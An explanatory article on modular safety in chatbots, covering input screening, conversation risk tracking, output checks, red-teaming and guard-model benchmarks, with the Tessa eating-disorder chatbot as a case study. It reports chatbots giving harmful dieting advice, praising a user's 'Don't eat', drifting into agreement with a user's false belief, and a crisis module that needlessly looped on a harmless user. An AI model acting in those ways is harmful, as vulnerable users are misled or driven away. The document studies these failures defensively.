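# Modular safety in dialogue systems: input screening, conversation state tracking and automated red-teaming

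## The parts of a dialogue system and where safety modules sit

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, whether to book a table, answer customers' questions or discuss someone's health or troubles. In most current chatbots, the replies come from a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. The model sometimes writes harmful things, and sometimes its answer is correct and polite but misses that the user is in danger. Developers therefore divide safety work among separate components around the model, an approach called modular safety. One component screens what users send, one tracks risk during the conversation, one checks replies before users see them, and another tests the whole system with simulated conversations.

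Safety modules that act on live conversations are usually called guardrails. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines them as external mechanisms that monitor and control a language model's conversations without changing the model. A guardrail can act before, during or after the model generates a response, and can examine a fragment of a word, a message or the whole conversation.

### The path of one message

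Suppose a pharmacy chain has a support chatbot that answers questions about prescriptions, deliveries and opening hours. When a customer sends a message, an input screen first classifies it, often with a guard model (a separate model that sorts messages and replies into safe and unsafe). The screen can let the message through, alter it (for instance, by masking a phone number) or stop it. If the screen stops the message, the customer gets a prepared text, and the response model (the language model that writes the replies) does not run.

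The next component updates the safety state, a record of the risk the customer has shown so far in the session. A session is one conversation from its first turn to its last, and a turn is one user message together with the system's reply. The safety state may be a single number or a few lines of notes. The response model then drafts a reply from the message and the conversation before it, and in some systems from the safety state too. An output check examines the draft, and if it passes, the customer sees it. If the draft fails, or if the safety state has crossed some limit, the system can escalate to a stronger response, such as a fixed crisis message, a more careful model or a human.

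Working systems follow this order with parts added or left out. NVIDIA's software library NeMo Guardrails first checks the user's message, then any documents fetched to support the answer, the course of the dialogue, any tools that the model calls, and finally the finished reply, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. The checks on the message and the reply are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. Neither page lists a separate stage for keeping a running record of risk.

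ChatGPT has safety measures at nearly every point of the path. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block replies that go against the model's safety training, and a small human team that reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company had also begun to escalate some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. The safety state came later, in the form of the "safety summaries" described in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, carries them from one conversation to the next and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety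 concern.

Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, happens outside this path, so no user waits for it to finish. People or software talk with a complete version of the system and report its failures to the developers, who change something before the next release. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into offensive replies, collected 5,784 such dialogues, and trained a new safety classifier on them. Software now does much of the provoking and grading. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), for example, runs large-scale simulations with AI psychotherapists and uses a language model to grade whether the therapist followed a four-step protocol once a crisis appeared.

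### Modules, prompts and training

Each of the four parts is a module, meaning a component with its own input, output and task that developers can test and replace without changing the rest of the system.

| Module | Input | Output | How developers test it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screen | The new message, sometimes with earlier ones | A score or a label | On messages that people have labelled safe or unsafe |
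| Safety state | The previous record and the latest turn | An updated record | On whole sessions with labels |
| Output check | The draft reply and the message it answers | Pass, edit or block | On labelled replies |
| Red-teaming | A complete version of the system | Transcripts with grades | By comparing its grades with those of human experts |

A safety rule in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the response model, is not a separate module. A line such as "never give calorie targets" produces no output of its own, so developers can test it only by comparing the whole chatbot with and without it. Reddy and Reddy (2025) made that comparison in *Preventing Another Tessa*. Tessa was an eating-disorder chatbot that its operator, a US charity, suspended in May 2023 after it recommended calorie deficits and weekly weigh-ins. On 50 synthetic prompts seeking such advice,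 a small language model blocked 2 with a generic prompt and 11 with a strict system prompt. When a judge model, a separately prompted language model, examined each draft before delivery, the system blocked all 50. The experiment is better evidence of the strict prompt's limits than of the judge's value. The strict prompt let through 39 requests of the kind it was written to block. The judge's result is harder to interpret because Reddy and Reddy do not report how many of their 50 safe prompts each version blocked, and a filter that refused everything would also have blocked all 50 harmful ones.

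Of their successful designs, the one that used the least text is only partly modular. The response model writes its answer and, in the same call, a verdict on whether the answer is safe. A few lines of ordinary code then discard the answer if the verdict is negative or unreadable, a rule engineers call fail-closed. This design also blocked 50 of 50 and used 1.5 times the text of the unprotected chatbot, compared with 2.1 times for the separate judge. The code that discards answers is a module because developers can test and replace it, but the verdict is not, because it comes from the same network in the same pass as the reply.

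Developers can also train the response model itself to be safe. Xu and colleagues compared this approach with a separate safety module, using the same kind of classifier for both. In one version, the classifier ran alongside the chatbot and checked messages from both user and bot. When it found something offensive, the bot gave a stock answer or changed the subject. In the other version, they used the classifier only to prepare training examples, replacing the reply to an offensive message with a change of subject. The chatbot trained on these examples then ran without a classifier. They saw merits in both. Developers can improve a separate classifier without changing the chatbot and attach it to any chatbot, but it uses extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out. Safety training stays in the model when someone downloads it, but it is harder to inspect,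 and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that parts of it may degrade as a conversation grows long.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue for keeping some safeguards outside the model, because prompts cannot guarantee a behaviour and training lowers the rate of bad replies without setting a hard limit. External classifiers, however, recognise only the categories that someone has defined and labelled. Most developers combine prompting, training and external classifiers. *Carolina Guide* (2026), an assistant for questions about university policy, refuses prohibited questions before it searches for documents, constrains the response model through its prompt, and then uses a separate check to correct minor violations in drafts and reject drafts with major ones.

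### From pipelines to one model, and back to parts

Modular dialogue systems are older than language models. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) describes the four-module pipeline used by most systems that booked restaurants and trains. A language-understanding module turned "How about a British restaurant in north part of town" into a query with two values, cuisine British and location north. A state tracker added these values to the user's earlier requests. A policy module used that state to choose the next action, and a generation module put the action into words. Each module had its own measure of quality. Most commercial systems still used this design in 2020 because engineers could see where a conversation had gone wrong.

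The modular design had problems that recur with safety modules. Improving one module did not always improve the whole system. Tests of single modules also assumed that the preceding module had made no mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in real conversation.

Language models then took over the work of the separate modules. *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2020) trained one network to do all the sub-tasks in sequence, including writing out the tracked state as text. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes a single neural model that replaces all four modules. General-purpose chatbots no longer write out the state and respond directly to the conversation so far.

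*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight language models on booking dialogues. When a user changes a request, such as the day of a booking, both the old and new values remain readable inside the network, and both still influence its output. The models often had the right information but failed to act on it. A small controller that read which parts of the request were active and corrected the model's database queries raised the share of exactly correct queries from 32% to 62%, but the share of completed tasks only from 27% to 37%. These figures are for bookings and can't be assumed to hold for signs of distress. Still, if a network loses track of which day the user wants, there is little reason to trust it to track reliably how much concern a conversation warrants, and it gives developers no record to check.

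Safety needs kept dialogue systems from losing their separate parts entirely, since chatbots in 2020 already ran with classifiers attached. *Banking Done Right* (2025) presents a bank's assistant in which guardrails, an intent classifier and several action agents each do one job, much as components did in the older pipelines. The tracker has also returned, but it now records different things. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) contrasts the old tracker, which recorded what the user wanted, with one that records how far the conversation has drifted from its starting point, what sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model's refusals are softening.

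### Why most flags are wrong

Most screens give each message a risk score and flag it as possibly unsafe when the score exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe messages that the screen flags, and specificity is the share of safe messages that it leaves alone. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. In 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated the content's severity, and that the company was tuning the thresholds.

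Neither number tells an operator how many flags are correct. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all messages that really are unsafe. With base rate p, the share of correct flags is

p × sensitivity ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is unsafe and that the screen has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.98. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are unsafe, and the screen flags 92 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 safe messages, or 1,998. Of the 2,090 flags, 92 are correct, or about 4%. A reviewer therefore reads about 23 flagged messages for each unsafe one.

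In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a mental-health filter from Verily, the health company where most of them work, on 1,800 simulated messages. In its weakest categories, the filter had a sensitivity of 0.917 and a specificity of 0.978. For crises of any kind, the values were 0.990 and 0.992. At those values, 72% of flags would be correct if 2% of messages involved a crisis, but only 11% if 1 in 1,000 did. On a second set of messages, specificity fell to 0.859, which would make fewer than 1% of flags correct at the 1 in 1,000 rate. OpenAI's general moderation model had a specificity of 0.999 on the simulated messages, which would make roughly 30% of its flags correct at that rate, but it missed 58% of the crises.

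The assumed base rate is, if anything, too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, half the rate in the example, which would reduce the share of correct flags to about 2%. The design of a screen therefore has to include what happens after a flag. An operator can tolerate 1,998 false alarms if a flag only makes the next reply more careful, but not if every flag calls a nurse to the telephone.

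### Eight ordinary messages

A harder case for the pharmacy's chatbot is a conversation in which a customer sends eight messages. She first asks when the nearest branch closes. She then mentions that she has slept badly since she lost her job, and asks whether her repeat prescription for sleeping tablets is ready. In the third message she asks to take her name off the family's shared account, and in the fourth she asks for help wording a short thank-you note to her sister. Next she asks where people in town find a new home for an older cat. She then asks whether she can collect two months of tablets at once, and in the seventh message she cancels all deliveries from next month. Finally, she asks a question that pharmacists hear every day, which is what happens if someone takes more than the dose on the label.

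Suppose the input screen scores messages from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. The first seven messages score below 0.2 and the eighth scores 0.35, so the screen flags none of them. The response model answers the eighth question accurately, in the words of the package leaflet, and the output check passes the answer. Only a component that analyzes all eight messages together could detect a reason for concern.

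Mishra and colleagues define this pattern as a session that is unsafe as a whole, although every turn scores below the turn threshold, and that would exceed a session threshold if the score took the history into account. Their test set of eight-turn conversations pairs unsafe sessions with harmless ones on the same topic. Somebody about to move abroad might, like the pharmacy's customer, close accounts, thank a sister, give away a cat and stock up on tablets, but would be puzzled to receive a crisis line number. A turn-by-turn screen with a specificity of 0.98 would wrongly flag about 15% of harmless eight-turn sessions at least once if its errors were independent, and it would still miss the pharmacy customer's session.

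## Failure modes and the component each is assigned to

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs" and gives the example of a software timeout that comes too early. One failure mode of the pharmacy's chatbot would be stating the wrong dose.

The cause is the reason for the failure, such as an outdated leaflet among the documents the chatbot searches. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a customer believing the wrong dose. If the customer takes that dose and falls ill, that is an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* likewise separates actual harms (AI incidents) from potential ones (AI hazards). ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, defines a hazard more loosely, as a "potential source of harm". The Johner Institute,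 a consultancy on medical-device regulation, points out that a software bug, the wrong medicine it displays on a screen and the wrong medicine itself all fit that definition.

Developers need to distinguish catching a failure from removing its cause, because a module can do the first without the second. For example, if a system repeats a wrong dose from an old leaflet, an output check that compares doses with a current database would stop the wrong dose, but the leaflet would stay in the system until someone deleted it.

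### How developers find failure modes

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents and sorted their causes into 14 failure modes, including hallucination, failed guardrails and malicious use. Public reports rarely reveal which component failed. The incident databases also define an incident as a single event, so they seldom include harm that builds up slowly. This is a serious gap for chatbots, where psychological risk often builds up gradually, according to research reviewed in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026).

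Operators can learn more from their own transcripts. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers who built Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, read its conversations every month for half a year while they were still refining it. The transcripts held 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and took at most 60 hours to read. They revealed failures that the scriptwriters had not foreseen. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them. Repairs sometimes caused new failures. After the team added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID, the message opt-out stopped working. The reviewers had no fixed criteria and did not measure how far they agreed, so other readers might have produced a different list.

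Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) does not depend on anything having gone wrong yet. Engineers have long used it for hardware, and an IEC standard, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), sets out how to plan, perform and document it. The usual steps appear in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods and Their Integration* (2025). Applied to the pharmacy's input screen, they would run as follows:

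1. The team writes down the component's function, which is to flag messages that suggest danger.
2. It lists the ways the function can fail. The screen may miss a dangerous message, flag a harmless one, or return a verdict that the next component cannot read.
3. It looks for causes, such as slang that was absent from the training data.
4. It traces the effects, first on the component and then on the whole system. A missed message goes unflagged, so the customer gets an ordinary reply.
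5. It scores each failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, which helps it decide what to fix first.
6. It proposes remedies.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts the method to AI by listing causes, warning signals and controls for each failure mode. When a system's users or source documents have changed since testing, one warning signal is a rising error rate on sentinel cases, a fixed set of test inputs with known answers.

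*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently reviewers apply a list of failure modes. A panel of eight experts drew up 14 failure modes for hospital discharge summaries written by a language model, and reviewers then looked for them in 36 summaries. By the second round, their agreement on which failure modes were present was moderate to substantial. Conversations would probably be harder to review, because a reviewer has to consider the order of the turns as well as their content.

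*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that FMEA starts from individual components. It can therefore miss failures that arise between them. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and does the wrong thing. No component seems to have failed when examined alone.

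System-level hazard analysis is meant for such cases. Its best-known form, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covers hazards among components that are each "working as designed" (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026). Analysts start from the losses people want to avoid and work back to the conditions that could produce them. They then identify the controllers, meaning the people, rules and software that are supposed to prevent those conditions. For each action a controller takes, they consider what would happen if it were missing, wrong, mistimed, out of order, too long or cut short.

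Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried this on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using a language model for much of the listing. They identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the chatbot, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50 and designed controllers for three of them. The method evidently produces more hazards than a small team can deal with, but it also finds problems outside the model. One unsafe action on their list was data scientists upgrading the model before checking how the new version worked with the rest of the system, and something close to this had already happened to Tessa.

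### What happened to Tessa

The chatbot Tessa used an introduction and eight scripted conversations to deliver Body Positive, a prevention programme for women at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and other universities wrote it, and it ran on the platform of X2AI, now known as Cass. After a clinical trial, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. NEDA offered it to visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not to those who appeared to have one already.

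The first known warning came that October. According to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the head of another eating-disorder organisation had screenshots of Tessa telling her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with "healthy" ones, and NEDA passed them on. Cass said the text was pre-scripted, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead Tessa's development, said her team had not written it. The text soon disappeared from Tessa, but its origin remained in dispute.

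On 31 March 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and make more use of its chatbot, Tessa. The news became public on 24 May, and many people went to try the chatbot. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and its answer mentioned healthy eating habits. When she asked for details, Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell published her account on 29 May, and NEDA took Tessa down the next day.

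Reddy and Reddy, who used this case in their experiment with filters, describe Tessa as "a scripted flow" and not as generative AI. Press reports from June 2023 contradict them. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, did not say whether Tessa had generative features when The Wall Street Journal first asked (*A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders*, 2023). He later confirmed to the newspaper that Cass had added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022 (*How a Chatbot Went Rogue*, 2023). He described it to public radio as a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and said that NEDA's contract covered the change.

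NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity, which believed the original closed system was still running. NEDA said in a statement to Cheddar News that the arrangement had left "zero opportunity for generative programming". The two organisations disagree about whether the generative feature was permitted, but both accept that it existed. The feature is the most likely source of the advice Maxwell received, which Thompson said the original designers would never have scripted.

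Even the original Tessa combined a script with an algorithm that classified users' answers as positive, negative or unsure. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that this algorithm alone made "rule-based" the wrong label, and Chan and colleagues themselves call Tessa a hybrid.

Reddy and Reddy derive eight failure patterns from the case and map each to controls in a security catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The last column below adds the component or procedure that would deal with each pattern.

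| Failure pattern | What Reddy and Reddy found in Tessa's case | Main type of NIST control | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak change control | Content departed from policy without proper review | Control of configuration changes | Change control |
| No triage of messages | Questions about dieting passed as ordinary traffic | Input validation | Input screen |
| No final check on replies | Calorie targets and weigh-ins reached users | Control of information flow | Output check |
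| No route to a human | Warning signs did not lead to a handoff | Incident handling | Escalation rules |
| No memory of risk | The system moderated each turn separately | Audit records | State tracker |
| Little monitoring or red-teaming | Harmful content stayed in use | Continuous monitoring | Evaluation |
| Unvetted supplier changes | Vendor changes produced unsafe behaviour | Supply-chain controls | Change control |
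| No automatic shutdown | Staff had to suspend Tessa by hand | Incident handling and recovery | Operating procedures |

Reddy and Reddy's account of the case relies on press coverage, and some of the patterns are better supported than others. The generative feature makes the two patterns about change control more convincing. The pattern about escalation looks overstated, since Chan and colleagues describe a crisis module on the vendor's platform that asked users about suicidal thoughts when certain words appeared. The module may not have covered dieting, but Tessa did have some response to a crisis.

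Only three of the eight patterns require a module that examines live conversations: the input screen, the output check and the state tracker, which updates the safety state. Buying the best available classifiers would not have given a developer any control over what the vendor installed.

Testing could have found the problem, but a brief test probably would not have. Cass determined that about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over the holiday weekend contained unhealthy advice, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, someone reading 100 random messages would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad message. The rate may have been even lower in an ordinary week, because many of that weekend's visitors were deliberately asking about weight loss. Complaints were a poor substitute for testing. The Wall Street Journal's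 first report said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints to NEDA, yet NEDA had received the screenshots from October 2022.

### Assigning each failure to a component

Developers can assign each failure mode to the first component that has enough information to detect it. The input screen handles failures that are detectable from a single message, and the output check handles those that appear in a reply. The state tracker handles failures that show only over a sequence of turns. Patterns that show only over many conversations are left to evaluation, which includes red-teaming and transcript review.

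A component that acts before it has enough evidence will flag many harmless messages. One that acts later than necessary may do so after the user has read the bad reply. Assigning a failure to a component means that the component's own tests must include that failure. Other components can still serve as a backup.

| Failure | Least evidence that reveals it | Responsible component |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful request | One message, such as a request for help forging a prescription | Input screen |
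| Explicit crisis disclosure | One message in which the user says she plans to end her life | Input screen, which starts a crisis response |
| Crisis hinted at over several turns | Several messages, like the eight from the pharmacy's customer | State tracker |
| Drifting purpose | Several messages, such as questions about storing tablets that turn into questions about selling them | State tracker |
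| Bad advice in answer to an ordinary question | One reply, read with the question | Output check |
| Growing agreement with a false belief | Several replies, read with the user's messages | State tracker, with evaluation to find out how common it is |
| Unannounced vendor change | A record of the change, which no conversation contains | Change control, with evaluation as a backup |
| Needless refusal | Refusals across many harmless conversations | Evaluation |

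The first two rows are assigned to the same component but need different responses. The pharmacy can simply refuse to help forge a prescription. But someone who has just disclosed a plan to end her life needs an answer, so a screen that only blocked her message would detect the danger and then make things worse.

Some chatbots already handle explicit crises at the input. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 mental health chatbots. One of them, Therabot, screens users' messages with a crisis-detection model. Another bypasses ChatGPT when it detects suicidality or self-harm and sends a prepared response with crisis lines. The review also found documented cases of chatbots missing suicidal thoughts, so assigning a failure to the right component does not ensure that the component catches it.

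The evidence for using a separate tracker to catch hints spread over several turns is only indirect. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) evaluated four language models over 157,054 simulated turns and found that they struggled with oblique signals of distress. This is a reason not to rely on the response model alone, but the simulations did not test whether a tracker would do better.

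### Cases that fit two components, or none

The user who answered "Don't eat" is a difficult case for the rule. Those two words could begin many harmless sentences, and the congratulations that followed would suit most healthy-eating goals. The failure is visible only to someone who reads the message and the reply together, preferably along with Tessa's question. The rule therefore assigns it to the output check, provided that the check receives the user's message as well as the draft, since it would always pass the draft alone.

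The developers replaced the congratulations with thanks for thinking about the question. They acknowledge that the new reply no longer praised the user for not eating but still did not address the fact that the user was not eating. A check for praise alone would have marked the problem as solved.

Growing agreement with a false belief fits two components for a different reason. Suppose a customer suspects that the pharmacy is tampering with her tablets. The chatbot first says that her worry is understandable, a few turns later that her reasons make sense, and finally that she is right not to trust the staff. The first reply is kind and the second might be acceptable, so the first component that could recognise the pattern is a tracker that follows the chatbot's replies as well as the customer's messages. The tracker can interrupt this conversation, but the rule that assigns detection to it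 doesn't determine who should repair the cause, which is in the response model. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a general tendency in language models to favour agreeable, validating replies over clinically appropriate ones. To reduce that tendency, developers have to retrain, re-prompt or replace the model, then evaluate it over many conversations to see whether the change worked.

Needless refusal is an unusual failure because the safety modules themselves often cause it. Hong and colleagues give the example of output validation that suppresses correct answers. When an input screen blocks a harmless question, no later component can detect the error, because the response model never runs and the output check has nothing to examine.

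Something similar happened with Tessa's crisis module. A user was asked about negative conversations about her body and replied that they were only "hurting myself." The phrase triggered a question about whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the exchange looped for ten more lines before she left for good. The preceding question made her meaning clear, so a screen with access to it might have avoided the mistake.

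The developers switched off triggers unrelated to the programme but kept the crisis module because it might eventually detect a real crisis. The module had fired nine times during the study. That is too few cases to tell whether the false alarms were worth it, and no one could tell from a single conversation, so the table lists needless refusal under evaluation.

An unannounced vendor change cannot be assigned to any of the modules that watch conversations. Maxwell's opening question was harmless, so the input screen had nothing to flag. An output check could have blocked the calorie advice, but it would not have revealed that a different kind of software was now writing the answers. The earliest evidence was in whatever record Cass kept of the upgrade.

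Change control is how such evidence gets to the people who need it. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers document every change to a model, prompt, policy or tool and retest the affected parts, because earlier test results may no longer hold. A charity that uses a vendor's chatbot would need a contract that defines which changes require its approval, a version number in the logs, new tests before each release, and a way to restore the previous version. A general clause about upgrades is evidently not enough, since Cass and NEDA disagreed about whether their contract covered a generative feature.

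Even a precise contract fails if the vendor does not report a change. The customer then has to detect the change itself, for instance by sending the chatbot the same test questions every day. The original Tessa took every reply from a finite script, so NEDA could easily have checked replies against the approved texts, and a single unapproved sentence would have revealed the new feature. A generative chatbot may word its answer differently each time, so a new sentence does not show that the system has changed. The customer has to compare the rates of bad replies before and after a suspected change, which takes thousands of replies when failures are as rare as Tessa's.

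## Screening what the user sends

Developers build input screens from word lists, labelled examples, a written policy, or signals inside the response model. Whatever the method, the screen usually has to classify each message in well under a second.

### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest screen compares each message with a list of words and patterns. A pattern is a short formula that matches many related phrases. Of the patterns Reddy and Reddy wrote for an eating-disorder chatbot, one matches "lose" or "cut" followed by "weight", and another matches any two- to four-digit number followed by "calories" or "kcal". Ordinary code does the matching, so the check takes almost no computation, and the matched phrase shows why the message was flagged.

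The two patterns miss a user who asks what helps someone slim down, but they stop one who writes "I'm frightened, all I think about is how to lose weight", even though the chatbot exists for people like her. Developers can add slang, misspellings and look-alike characters, but a longer list also stops more harmless messages.

A trained classifier learns the distinction from labelled messages. Developers adjust it until its scores match the labels, and it can then score wordings that nobody thought to put on a list. It needs many labelled messages, though, and Reddy and Reddy point out that a pilot project seldom has enough.

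The AI company Reflection released an open classifier in November 2026. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 60,361 records labelled by a jury of language models and 106,978 scored by a larger "teacher" model. The jury agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of replies, so the classifier has probably learned some of the jury's mistakes. It reads a message once and returns 14 scores, one for each category of harm, without writing any text. An operator can set a lower threshold for self-harm than for fraud, but changing what counts as self-harm takes much more work, because it requires relabelling examples and retraining the classifier.

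### Guard models that read a written policy

Some newer guard models take two inputs: the user's message and a policy the developer has written in plain language. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open models that reason about the policy before giving a verdict. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced a smaller model that treats moderation as answering a question about a document and returns a score. The pharmacy could ask it, "Does this message seek prescription medicine without a prescription?" and later reword the question without retraining the model.

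Many well-known guard models work only with their built-in categories. According to a comparison in *TRACE* (2026), these include Llama Guard (versions 1 to 4), ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, while gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard accept categories written by the developer.

This flexibility takes more computing time. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model at its highest setting wrote an average of 1,758 tokens (words or fragments of words) per item. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate.

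A more detailed instruction does not always help. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) asked four general-purpose models to classify the same 1,400 messages, first with a one-line instruction and then with a longer one that listed 11 categories of harm. With the longer instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 89.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 74.5% to 84.5%. A developer therefore has to test a policy's wording on the model that will apply it.

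### Probes on the response model's activations

While a language model processes text, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, its activations, for every token. The software normally uses them and throws them away. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

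p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

A probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses activations the response model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

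Training a probe is less simple, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to score every token, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. To deal with this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word could not raise a flag. They also gave most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful, so that it was not penalized for rating a harmless opening as harmless. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, the resulting probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. That was almost as good as a separately trained guard model, although the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

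A probe works only with the model whose activations it was built for, and only someone who runs that model can install it. If the pharmacy rents its response model over the internet, it has to use another kind of screen.

### Two thresholds and the band between them

A screen with one threshold can only block a message or let it through. Reddy and Reddy suggest using two. The screen blocks messages that score at or above the upper threshold and lets through those that score at or below the lower one. Messages in between go to review, or the chatbot asks the user what she means.

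The customer's eighth message to the pharmacy, about taking more than the dose on the label, scored 0.35. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, it would fall into the middle band. The chatbot could then answer the question and kindly ask whether she is all right. Most people who send that message are just curious or careful, but being asked does them little harm.

Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models, has a third label between "safe" and "unsafe". This label, "controversial", is for content whose status depends on the context or on whose policy applies (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). An operator can treat these messages as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). How many messages fall into this middle band depends heavily on the traffic.

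The larger Qwen3Guard model caught 94.9% of harmful requests in strict mode and 82.3% in loose mode on the clear-cut messages used by Waibl and colleagues. About one harmful request in eight therefore fell into the middle band, flagged in strict mode but not in loose mode, and no harmless ones did. Ovalle and colleagues used a harder set with many borderline requests. Strict mode flagged 29.3% of the safe requests in that set and loose mode 5.9%, which puts nearly a quarter of them in the middle band. Their published scores imply that strict mode caught about 86% of harmful requests and loose mode only about 50%. On similarly difficult requests, an operator who cannot review the middle band has to choose between missing about half of the harmful requests and flagging more than a quarter of the safe ones.

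### How well current guard models do

Waibl and colleagues, who do not sell guard models, tested 33 screening systems from 17 developers under the same conditions. For input screening, they used 1,100 plainly harmful and 300 plainly harmless requests. Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris with seven other open models on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests, many borderline, and set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe ones. The first three columns of figures below come from Waibl and colleagues and the last from Ovalle and colleagues. A dash means the model was not in that test.

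| Guard model | Plainly harmful requests caught | Plainly safe requests flagged | Delay per message | Harmful requests caught on the harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | – | – | – | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 s | 66.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | 43.2% |
| Shieldstral 3B | – | – | – | 40.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 s | – |
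| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | – |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | – |

Qwen3Guard outperforms gpt-oss-safeguard on plain requests but does worse on harder ones. Different policies may explain part of this reversal. The labels on the harder set follow Iris's rules, which gpt-oss-safeguard received in its prompt, while Qwen3Guard applied its own. Iris was trained on those rules, so its lead is probably smaller under other policies. On ten public test sets, filtered to fit Iris's policy, the best general-purpose model scored slightly higher than Iris. Several models scored so well on some of these sets that Ovalle and colleagues doubt the sets can still distinguish between good guard models.

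General-purpose models competed well in the independent test too. With a one-line instruction, the open model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 0.3% of the safe ones. It took 0.72 seconds per message, almost four times as long as Qwen3Guard. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests moderation of several media, two of the three best systems were general-purpose models.

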